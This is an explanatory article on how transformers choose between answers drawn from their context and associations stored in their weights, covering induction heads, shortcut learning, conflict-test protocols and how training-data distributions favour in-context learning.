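# Shortcuts versus in-context learning in transformers: when a model follows a learned cue and ignores its context

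## Two ways a transformer can reach an answer

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Such a model can answer a question using the text in its input or something it retained from training, and often both give the same result. Which one it uses matters when the results differ. For example, a model that summarises a contract should report the sum in that contract, even if most similar contracts specify a different one.

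### Training, weights and context

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the input, also called the context, differs from one use to the next.

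Attention moves information between positions in the context. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. If x_j is the vector that represents position j, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij · W · x_j to position i, where A_ij is the share of attention that i gives to j and the matrix W determines what the head copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the weights that determine where information comes from are separable from the weights that determine what is copied.

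### In-context and in-weight learning

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the names Alan Baker and Alan Turing, which make a convenient example. Suppose a text mentions Alan Baker, an English number theorist, and a page later the model has to predict the word after "Alan". The context favors "Baker", but the model's weights favor "Turing" because it followed "Alan" far more often in the training data.

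A model that completes the name with "Baker" is using in-context learning (ICL), which means it takes its answer from the input without any change to its weights. A model that writes "Turing" is relying on in-weight learning (IWL), an association stored in its weights during training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) draws the contrast in these terms and describes IWL as slow, because it takes many examples and many weight updates. ICL can work from a single mention, but its effect doesn't persist once that mention is removed. If the sentence about Alan Baker is deleted and the model is run again, it goes back to writing "Turing".

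*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two senses in which researchers use "in-context learning". Many mean only few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model solves one more. Others mean any improvement in prediction that comes from having more preceding text, which they measure by how much the loss falls from the early tokens of a document to the later ones. The Alan example is in-context learning in the broader sense.

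Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, turn the distinction into a small formal model. One predictor, g, sees only the query, which here is the word "Alan". Another, h, outputs a weighted average of the labels that appear in the context. The combined prediction is

f = α · g + (1 − α) · h,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from input to input. To put invented numbers on it, let g give "Turing" a probability of 0.9 and let h give "Baker" 0.95. With α at 0.8, "Turing" gets at least 0.72 and wins. With α at 0.2, "Baker" gets at least 0.76. A real transformer has no single dial of this kind, and its two routes share many of the same weights. The formula is still a useful way to keep apart two things that can go wrong. A model may be unable to extract the answer from the context (a poor h), or it may be able to and still give the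 stored answer more weight (a high α).

### How an induction head works

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues first described it in transformers with two layers. The circuit requires two attention heads in different layers.

At each position, the first head attends to the previous position and copies that token into the current position's vector. The vector at "Baker" then encodes both the current token, "Baker", and the one before it, "Alan".

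The second head matches and copies. At the later "Alan", its query matches positions whose previous token was "Alan". The vector at "Baker" fits, so the head attends there and raises the probability of "Baker". The marking step is necessary because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Baker" and the second "Alan" share no information at the start. The standard construction therefore needs two layers.

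The procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Stored statistics cannot help the model predict such a sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

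In the simplest stored token-to-token map, the vector for the current token passes straight through the network to the output, and the weights along the way convert "Alan" into a high score for "Turing". Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. It doesn't attend to earlier positions, so it can express only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack" in their example. The table shows what each mechanism outputs for four inputs that end in a first name.

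| Input | Induction head | Stored map |
|---|---|---|
| "Alan Turing … Alan" | Turing | Turing |
| "Alan Baker … Alan" | Baker | Turing |
| "… Alan", with no earlier mention | nothing to copy | Turing |
| "Zorvik Pell … Zorvik", an invented name | Pell | no association |

Both mechanisms can develop in one network. Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on word pairs and found that learning concentrated in four components of the weights. Three form an induction head (attend to the previous token, match, read out the result), and the fourth stores each token's usual partner. The model showed in-context learning when it had only the first three components and in-weights learning when it had only the fourth.

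The mechanisms are more complicated in large models. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the ordinary transformers used as a baseline had 13 to 15 induction heads at work on a copying test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a further type that copies whole words or names rather than single tokens. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most ICL in models of every size, but their evidence was causal only for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. Large models also store much more than pairs of neighbouring words. Their parametric knowledge, meaning the facts in their weights, includes the capital of Hungary as well as Alan Turing's surname.

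### Shortcuts and cues

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together several failures that researchers had treated separately. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, such as a metal token in the picture, and these helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others.

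A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by using a feature whose link to the answer breaks elsewhere. That feature is the cue: grass, the metal token, or the word "Alan" in the running example. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons appeared in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: go by shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects could appear anywhere.

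In transformers that should use their context, shortcuts take three main forms, and they fail in different ways.

One way a transformer can reach an answer is to use a stored association and ignore the context, as when it writes "Turing" after "Alan" in a text about Alan Baker. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) give another example in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. The sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" describes a visit, but a model asked how Gates and Microsoft are related in it may answer that Gates founded the company, which is true but isn't what the sentence says.

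A shortcut can also copy its answer from the context and still be wrong, if it locates the answer by position. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In their training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With four fillers in each stretch, the answer is at position 6 and the second trigger is at position 11. In any such sequence of length T, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2, so a model can reach 100% training accuracy by copying the middle token without matching the triggers. If the second stretch has eight fillers instead, the sequence has 15 tokens and this model copies the filler at position 8. An induction head would still find the answer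 at position 6.

The third form is a spurious feature in the context's examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled examples in the prompt and attached a meaningless trigger, such as a common word, to those with one label. They then added the same trigger to test sentences with the opposite label. On a set of film reviews, the accuracy of GPT-2 large dropped from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. On test sentences without the trigger, the altered prompts changed accuracy by less than five points in all but one case, so the trigger did not simply make the prompt harder to use. GPT-2 and the OPT models in the same study are old and weak by current standards, so the figures are little guide to models in use now. They do establish that ICL is no guarantee against shortcuts, because the models learned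 the wrong rule from the prompt itself, without any change to their weights.

### Why the training loss cannot tell two rules apart

For a training set of N inputs x with correct answers y, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(y | x).

The sum covers only the training inputs, so two rules that assign the same probabilities on all of those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ on others. If every Alan in a collection of texts is Alan Turing, and every sentence that ends in "Alan" has an earlier mention of the full name, an induction head and a stored map would both predict "Turing" each time. A loss of zero would then show that the model has a rule that works, but not which one. Held-out texts from the same collection would not help either, because the rules agree on those too. The rules make different predictions only on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose inputs are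 constructed differently from the training data so that the shortcut no longer works.

A few exceptions in the training data give copying a slightly lower loss than the stored map. If one repeated "Alan" in a thousand refers to Alan Baker, a model that ignores the context and gives "Turing" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of about 0.008 on these predictions, while a model that copies perfectly has a loss of zero. Once a model has the stored map, learning to copy can therefore reduce its loss very little.

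When two functions fit the training data equally well, the loss does not determine which one a transformer learns. That depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights, and on the general tendency of networks to learn the simpler function.

### When stored knowledge is the better source

IWL is sometimes more useful than ICL. If "Alan" has not appeared earlier in the context, "Turing" is a sensible guess, and the induction head has nothing to copy. If an earlier page contains the misprint "Alan Turimg", copying reproduces the misprint. IWL is a shortcut only when the stored link fails and the context would have given the right answer.

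The context can also be wrong. In May 2024, a search engine that used a language model advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, observe that both answers were faithful to the pages the system had retrieved, a forum joke and a satirical article. They argue that no fixed policy can be right everywhere. Let π be the share of cases in which the context is right, and score +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model that always follows its context then scores 2π − 1 on average, which is close to 1 when π is near 1 and close to −1 when π is near 0. A model that always trusts its memory isn't misled by wrong contexts, but it also can't use the information in good ones.

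Whether a model should rely on its prompt or its stored knowledge depends on the use. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the football World Cup. A model whose training data ended before the 2026 final has Argentina stored as world champions, but it should answer Spain if the prompt reports Spain's victory. The same reliance on the prompt is a weakness when an attacker has planted false statements in it. The wording of the task also matters. A model asked what a document states should follow the document, even where the document is wrong. When the question asks for the model's own knowledge, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats resistance to the same document as correct.

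## Testing whether a model follows the context or the cue

A conflict test is an out-of-distribution test that uses inputs on which the cue and the context point to different answers. By itself, it shows only whether the model followed the cue or the context. Testing whether the model could have used the other one requires two more sets of inputs.

### The three-set protocol

1. Write down both candidate rules precisely enough that each predicts an answer for any input. "Uses the context" is too vague. "Repeat the word that followed the earlier mention of this first name" is precise enough, and so is "give the most common surname for this first name".
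2. Build a conflict set, on which the two rules give different answers, and record both answers for every item. The text about Alan Baker belongs here.
3. Build a new-item set, which only the context can answer. Invented names such as Zorvik Pell work because the weights contain no surname for them.
4. Build a weights-only set, in which the context is uninformative. The text might mention other people, but no Alan before the final "Alan".
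5. Score all three sets at several points in training, alongside ordinary held-out data.

The test inputs should match the training data as closely as possible in length, layout and vocabulary. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect an unfamiliar format.

Suppose the cue and the context agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary test items, and the context is right on the other 50. A model that uses only the cue scores 95% on this test and 0% on a conflict set, while a model that uses only the context scores 100% on both. If a model gets every agreeing item right and follows the context in a share c of conflicts, its ordinary accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05c. Ordinary accuracy therefore differs by only five percentage points between a model that never follows the context in conflicts and one that always does, and a model with 97% accuracy follows the context in only 40% of them. The 50 natural conflicts are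 also too few to estimate c precisely. At c = 0.5, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 constructed conflicts.

It helps to count separately the outputs on the conflict set that match the context, those that match the cue, and those that match neither. The conflict column in the table gives the percentage of items on which the model follows the context. A model that guesses between two labels scores about 50%, so a score of 0% is evidence that the model is following a consistent rule rather than guessing.

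| New items | Weights only | Conflict | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Uses the context and has stored little |
| High | High | High | Has both rules, and the context prevails |
| High | High | Low | Has both rules, and the stored answer prevails |
| Low | High | Low | Has only the stored association |
| Low | High | High | Has both rules, but copies only familiar items |
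| Low | Low | High | Copies familiar items and has stored little |
| High | Low | Low | Can copy, but also has a stored association that works only in some contexts |
| Low | Low | Low | Has learned neither rule, or has learned a hybrid of the two |

The formula f = α · g + (1 − α) · h combines a stored predictor g with a context-based predictor h, and α sets the balance between them. The new-item set tests h, the weights-only set tests g, and the conflict set shows α.

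*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the hybrid in the last row. The model was a two-layer transformer trained on short sequences of two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could copy the label from the context or remember it from training. The tests closely match the protocol. One set replaced the familiar labels with 0 and 1, another removed the relevant character and its label from the context, and a third swapped the two labels.

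On the swapped labels, the model followed the context almost every time early in training and almost never by the end. Its score on the replaced labels rose and then fell again, and its weights-only score never got much above chance. The model had still stored which label belonged to which character, though its three final scores didn't show this. Singh and colleagues found it with a fourth set, in which the right label appeared in the context next to the wrong character. The model was right 98.7% of the time on this set, because it could output a label only if that label was somewhere in the context. The fourth set is worth adding whenever all three scores are low and ordinary accuracy is high. Testing one checkpoint isn't enough, since the same model would have passed the swapped-label test early in training and failed it later.

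Tasks such as translation have no single right label, so the scores have to measure similarity instead. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, tracked three such scores while fine-tuning language models:

- The in-weights score compares the model's output under a random context with its output under no context.
- The in-context score rises when the output resembles the answers attached to similar inputs. One example in the context is always a paraphrase of the test input with the correct answer.
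- The copy score uses the same context with the answers shuffled among the inputs. It rises when the output resembles an answer that is not attached to the paraphrase.

The copy score is necessary because a model that repeats whatever answer is nearby would also look responsive to its context. The in-weights score measures stability rather than correctness, so a model that gives the same bad translation with and without examples scores well.

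The three-set plan also carries over to conflicts about well-known facts in commercial models and to test suites built from biographies.

### Planted shortcuts and the shortcut rate

In most training data, nobody knows every cue a model might pick up, but a researcher can plant a known one. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, so every numerical answer is a single digit. One model wrote out its whole calculation and could read all of it at every step, as in standard chain-of-thought reasoning. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each sub-calculation and passed back only the result.

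During training, a planted signal S always equalled the right answer. In one version, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a sub-calculation with the result z. The researchers set Y to (z − z⁴) mod 10, which makes the final answer z. If z is 3, z⁴ is 81, or 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A chain-of-thought model can do this addition, or it can copy the 3 already in its written calculation. In the conflict set, Y takes a random value. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies still writes 3.

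The shortcut rate is the share of conflict items on which the model outputs S:

shortcut rate = (conflict items answered with S) / (all conflict items).

Yang, Li and colleagues tried six planted signals, with 300 ordinary and 300 conflict items for each. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Planted signal | Chain of thought, ordinary accuracy | Chain of thought, conflict accuracy | Chain of thought, shortcut rate | Recursive model, conflict accuracy |
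|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deep sub-calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Number inside an intermediate step | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions of zero results | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

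Unlike accuracy, the shortcut rate can distinguish a model that follows the planted signal from one that guesses. A model that guesses digits at random would also be right about 10% of the time, but it would match S only about 10% of the time, so a shortcut rate of 88% rules out guessing. The rate also shows where the planted signal doesn't explain the errors. For the sum of the last three results, accuracy and shortcut rate add up to 80.7%, so at least 19% of the outputs fit neither rule, and that model had learned something else as well.

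The recursive model, which doesn't receive S, is a control. Its high scores confirm that the conflict items are still solvable. The control only works if the signal doesn't leak into the recursive model's input, which is why the expression squares z twice. Fourth powers modulo 10 can only be 0, 1, 5 or 6, so they don't reveal z. The researchers dropped versions in which a one-to-one code for z reached the recursive model, because it could then learn the same shortcut.

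The networks had only about 10 million parameters, and the planted signal matched the answer in every training example. The rates therefore don't show how often large models take shortcuts on natural text.

### Measuring the strength of a cue

A conflict test can also measure how strongly a model prefers one feature to another. Suppose a classifier should separate code from prose, but all the code in its training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Language and content then predict the label equally well. The conflict inputs are Spanish prose and English code. After fine-tuning on such data, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B classifies by language, so it puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code.

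The size of the preference is a log-odds. For each conflict input, take the natural logarithm of the probability of the label that fits its language divided by the probability of the label that fits its content. The average over Spanish prose and English code, with equal weight for each, is D(language, content). It is positive if language prevails. Once many pairs of features have such a score, a least-squares fit can give each feature i a single strength s_i, so that

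D(i, j) ≈ s_i − s_j.

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 9 and content 3 (invented numbers), D would be 6, and the label that fits the language would be about 400 (e⁶) times as likely as the other.

Strength scores fitted for 37 text features in Qwen3-1.7B correctly predict which of two features wins 92.4% of the time, even when that pair is left out of the fitting. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, are among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy are among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies will therefore tend to learn another feature if one accompanies the lies in its training data.

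The strengths depend on the training method. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, produces a ranking that agrees only loosely with the one from fine-tuning. Near-ties are also unreliable, because about 40% of those fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave almost every input the same label. For a few pairs, the winner depends on which values occur together in the training texts. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learns mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learns confidence. A careful test therefore includes both pairings.

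### Held-out combinations

A model that uses its context may still generalise from it in an unexpected way. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) introduced an early test of this, the partial-exposure test. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used it to compare how transformers generalise from information in their context and from information stored in their weights.

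Each item has two features, such as a color and a shape, and only one of them determines the label. The model sees three of the four combinations and has to label the fourth. In one prompt for a language model, the examples, repeated and shuffled, were a red triangle and a red square, both labeled "hib", and a blue square, labeled "fep". The simplest rule is that color determines the label, which makes a blue triangle "fep". A model that instead compares the blue triangle with each example should choose each label about half the time, because the blue triangle shares one feature with the red triangle and one with the blue square.

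Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data followed the rule every time when the examples were stored in their weights. When the examples were in the context, the models split evenly between the two labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based in context, while one with 1 billion was not. The researchers measured this against a control prompt without the red square, because the large model already favored color. Training a small transformer on sequences that required the rule made it fully rule-based in context.

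A model that relies on its context can still score 50% on the new-item set if it matches examples instead of inferring a rule. To distinguish this from guessing, the experiment with small transformers included a third label, which a guessing model would also have chosen sometimes.

Information in a model's weights doesn't always lead to broader rules than information in its context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, for instance to reversed relations and simple deductions, although fine-tuning handled some reversals. The 2025 paper used different tasks and models from the 2022 study, which didn't test learning from weights in large language models.

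The most detailed follow-up is from October 2026. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, wrote prompts that define word endings. In one, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and requests the missing one, a big, many "wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the most similar example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". The measure is

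P(copy) = p(copied form) / [p(copied form) + p(correct form)].

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion parameters, was at 0.80, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B was at 0.09.

A multiple-choice score can overstate how often a model will produce the correct form in use. OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first among four options on 69% of prompts but wrote it unaided on only 30%.

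### Why attention to the context is not enough

Checking whether the model attends to the relevant part of its context can't replace these tests, because attention weights don't show what a head copies, and later layers may ignore what it copies. The hybrid model of Singh and colleagues attended to the right label in the context and copied it, but it found that label through a stored association and ignored the pairing given in the context.

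He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model that attends to examples also uses them, by training a model to change its attention. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts with four solved examples, once with the correct labels and once with the labels permuted. Their attention measure is the average distance between the final token's attention patterns in the two cases, with a maximum of √2 (about 1.414). Their behavioural measure is the accuracy with correct labels minus the accuracy with permuted ones. If attending to the examples meant using them, a rise in the attention measure should widen the accuracy gap.

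Fine-tuning that rewarded the attention measure raised it from 0.516 to 1.413. The accuracy gap on held-out questions ended at −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.371 early in the run to 0.279, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The most-attended token was a label 58% of the time before this training and 26% of the time afterwards, when the model attended mostly to punctuation, formatting and the body of the examples.

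The accuracy gap was also close to zero in three comparison models fine-tuned without the attention reward, so these questions could hardly have shown a loss of context use. On a separate test with arbitrary labels, the attention-trained model had the largest gap, 0.352, compared with 0.306 before fine-tuning and 0.188 after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. The experiment shows that attention can change enormously with no matching change in behaviour on a given task. It covers only one older model and does not establish that the model stopped using its context in general.

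### What blocking and ablation add

An intervention gives stronger evidence than an attention map because it tests whether changing the computation changes the answer. One method blocks attention from the answer position to a chosen part of the prompt without changing the text. Yang, Guo and colleagues used this method in their word-ending test, measuring the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the ending of the similar example moved this difference from −2.1 to +2.6, which switched the model's preference from the copied form to the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word "many" in the request moved it from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines changed little in either model. Raw attention weights did not separate copying models from the others well enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

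Blocking can also show a change before it appears in accuracy. During the training of OLMo-2-7B, the similar example had the larger effect on the answer until at least 336 billion tokens, and the requested value had the larger effect by 630 billion. Accuracy on the four options rose above chance only at about 1.5 to 1.8 trillion tokens. Not every model followed this order. In an older OLMo run, the lasting switch came after accuracy had begun to rise.

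A large drop in accuracy after blocking an attention path is good evidence that the model used that path. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26.8% on average when the answer options could no longer attend to the context. A small drop is harder to interpret. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that blocking removes only the direct path, so other tokens can still attend to the blocked text and pass information on. In its experiment on models that process images and text, cutting the direct path to the question reduced accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532.

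Ablation disables particular attention heads to test whether a proposed circuit is responsible for the behaviour. The test needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads, since damage anywhere in a network can change its output. Ablation can also show that removing one rule doesn't make the model follow the other. When Yang, Guo and colleagues replaced the outputs of 16 induction heads in Pythia-2.8B with outputs from other prompts, the model's success at writing combinations it had been shown fell from 81% to 56%, while its success at the missing combination rose only from 5% to 11%.

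Two rules may also share a circuit. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, the same second-layer heads served both in-context learning and the later hybrid strategy, so disabling them would harm both. Researchers should therefore rerun all the test sets after an ablation, not just the one that measures copying.

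## Which training data favour the context, and why

Two transformers with the same architecture can give opposite answers on a conflict set if their training data differed. Reading the context hardly lowers the training loss when a stored association predicts nearly every answer, but lowers it much more when many items are new or their answers change from one sequence to the next. Experiments on small models had shown this by 2024, and a theorem from July 2026 quantifies part of the effect.

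### The 2022 experiments with handwritten characters

Much of the later research builds on experiments that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. Language models learn from their context even though nobody designs their training for this, and the researchers suspected that the statistics of language were partly responsible. They tested this with Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a final drawing that a 12-layer transformer had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels.

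Some of the sequences were "bursty", meaning that they repeated items several times that were absent from most other sequences, as a news article might repeat an unusual surname. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the final one, so the model could also copy the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so repeating the most common label was not enough. The other sequences contained random characters, so their context rarely helped.

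Chan and colleagues tested ICL with characters that the model had never seen and a choice of two labels, so guessing would give 50%. They tested IWL with familiar characters that did not appear in the context. A larger share of bursty sequences in training improved ICL and weakened IWL. With that share fixed at 90%, three other changes also strengthened ICL:

- More classes. Going from 100 characters to 1,600 made each one rarer. Rotated and mirrored copies extended the set to 12,800 classes and strengthened ICL again, although some characters look the same after rotation and therefore ended up with several labels.
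- Changing labels. Each character had several possible labels, but only one of them within any given sequence. A memorised label was then often wrong, while the label in the context was always right.
- More variation within a class. Using all 20 drawings of a character, rather than a single one, made it harder both to memorise a character and to recognise it in the context. Memorisation suffered more.

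Even after the same number of exposures to each character, the model with 1,600 classes memorised them much more slowly, so fewer exposures alone do not explain the effect of rarity.

Most of these models were good at ICL or IWL but not both. The exception came from a Zipfian distribution, which has a few very common classes and many rare ones. The frequency of the k-th most common class is proportional to 1/kᵃ, so a larger exponent a means more skew. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 0.08% of the items at a = 0, where all classes are equally frequent, and 29% at a = 1. At a = 3, the top three make up 97%.

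When the exponent a was 0, the model showed only in-context learning (ICL). At a = 1, it could still learn new characters from the context and had also memorised the ten most common classes. At higher exponents it lost ICL. It did not memorise the rarer classes at any exponent. Word frequencies in many languages have an exponent of about 1, which may explain why language models can both learn from context and memorise. Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best exponent may depend on the training setup.

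Learning from the context also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned from the context, even with the same training data and number of parameters as the transformer.

### Reddy's smaller task and the sudden appearance of ICL

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects in a much simpler setting. Random vectors replaced the drawings, and the network had only two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. The context contained N = 8 labelled items, and there were L = 32 possible labels.

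Reddy explains the result as a race between ICL and IWL. Both lower the same loss, so whichever develops first leaves little loss for the other to reduce. More classes and more variation within a class slow memorisation, and more copies of the relevant item in the context speed up ICL. Under a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, the network memorises the common classes, but the rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to develop. Once the head works, the loss is close to zero for every class and memorisation stops.

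The training data can determine in advance which strategy a network learns. When some training sequences had no matching item in the context, Reddy's network always ended up with IWL, because only memorising labels works for every sequence. When some of the sequences instead contained new items with randomly assigned labels, which only ICL can solve, the network learned both.

In these runs, ICL accuracy rose slowly for a long time and then jumped. In the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 (3%) to 1/8 (12.5%). The induction head formed when accuracy jumped.

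Reddy reproduced this pattern with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers, all of which start at zero. In the notation used here, p is how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, and m is how strongly the query attends to a label whose preceding item matches it. The third number, c, is how well the classifier translates the vector it receives into the right label. With

y = m · eᵖ / (eᵖ + N),

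the loss is

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1) · e^(−z) + (L − N) · e^(−z′)],

where z = c · (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N) and z′ = c · e^y/(e^y + 2N). The number z is the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the labels that do not appear there.

At the start, the loss is ln 32, or about 3.47. Changing m has no effect while c is zero, and changing p has no effect while m is zero, so only c has a nonzero slope. That slope is −(L − N)/(L · (2N + 1)), or about −0.044 for these values. As c grows, the network learns to rule out the 24 labels that are not in the context, and the loss falls towards ln 8, or about 2.08. A larger c makes the slope for m steeper, and a larger m does the same for p. The three then reinforce one another, and the loss drops sharply.

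The easy partial solution therefore helps the network find the full one. Reddy checked this by setting L equal to N, so that every label appeared in the context and the network could rule none out. The slope for c at the start is then zero too. A simplified network learned to use the context in only two of six runs and got stuck at a worse solution in the other four. The full two-layer network also failed to learn ICL reliably.

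### People and transformers on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2026) compared human learners with a network modelled on Reddy's. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested 530 people in a series of experiments. On each trial, participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose a digit. During training, the ring always included a copy of the middle picture, and the right digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they could work it out from feedback or memorise the digit for each picture.

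The researchers varied how often pictures repeated as the query by changing the exponent of the distribution they were drawn from. At an exponent of 0, each picture was the query once in 150 trials. At an exponent of 4, one picture was the query 139 times. Another group saw a mixture, with half the queries drawn from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with an exponent of 2. The table gives average human accuracy on new pictures, which required the rule, and on familiar pictures missing from the ring, which required memory. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10%.

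| Training distribution | New pictures | Familiar pictures, no copy in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (exponent 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Highly skewed (exponent 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Half uniform, half skewed | 65.6% | 57.4% |

Small transformers behaved similarly. Uniform data gave them nearly perfect ICL and no useful memory of the pictures, and skewed data did the opposite. Both people and transformers shifted from the rule to memory at an exponent of about 1. A conflict test, in which the ring implied a different digit from the one in training, showed the same shift.

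The results for individual models cast doubt on the idea that an exponent of 1 gives a single model both abilities. At this exponent, about half of the transformers learned to use the context, and none became good at both. Averaging their scores would wrongly suggest that each model had a balance of the two. Larger versions with up to ten layers gave the same result. The disagreement with Chan and colleagues may partly reflect a difference in scoring. Chan and colleagues scored common and rare classes separately, and their model combined ICL with memory only for the ten most common classes. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used a single memory score and drew test pictures at their training frequencies.

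The mixture worked much better, producing good scores on both tests in 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people. This agrees with Reddy's result for mixed data and suggests that a model needs enough repetition to memorise some items and enough new items to make the context useful. A moderate skew may provide too little repetition and too few new items.

The order of training had different effects on the two kinds of learner. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later were better at applying the rule than people with the opposite order, and their memory was equally good. Transformers lost whatever they had learned in the first half when the data changed. (The paper's methods section has the two orders the other way round, but its main text and figures agree with each other.)

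### How a stored association reduces the in-context gradient

Reddy's race explains why one way of answering can hold back another, but not by how much. Musat and colleagues derived the size of this effect for a transformer that completes word pairs, such as "Alan" and "Turing". The gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, determines the direction and size of each training step, so an induction head develops slowly if the gradient towards it is small.

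Their model had two attention layers with one head each. Its weights could change in 28 interpretable directions, but only four grew appreciably in training. Three of these form an induction head, and the fourth stores each common token's usual partner.

With only the three induction directions left, the model completed 75% of new pairs from the context, compared with 77% for the full model. When any one of the three was missing, it completed 5% or fewer. With only the stored associations, it scored 99% on familiar pairs that did not appear in the context.

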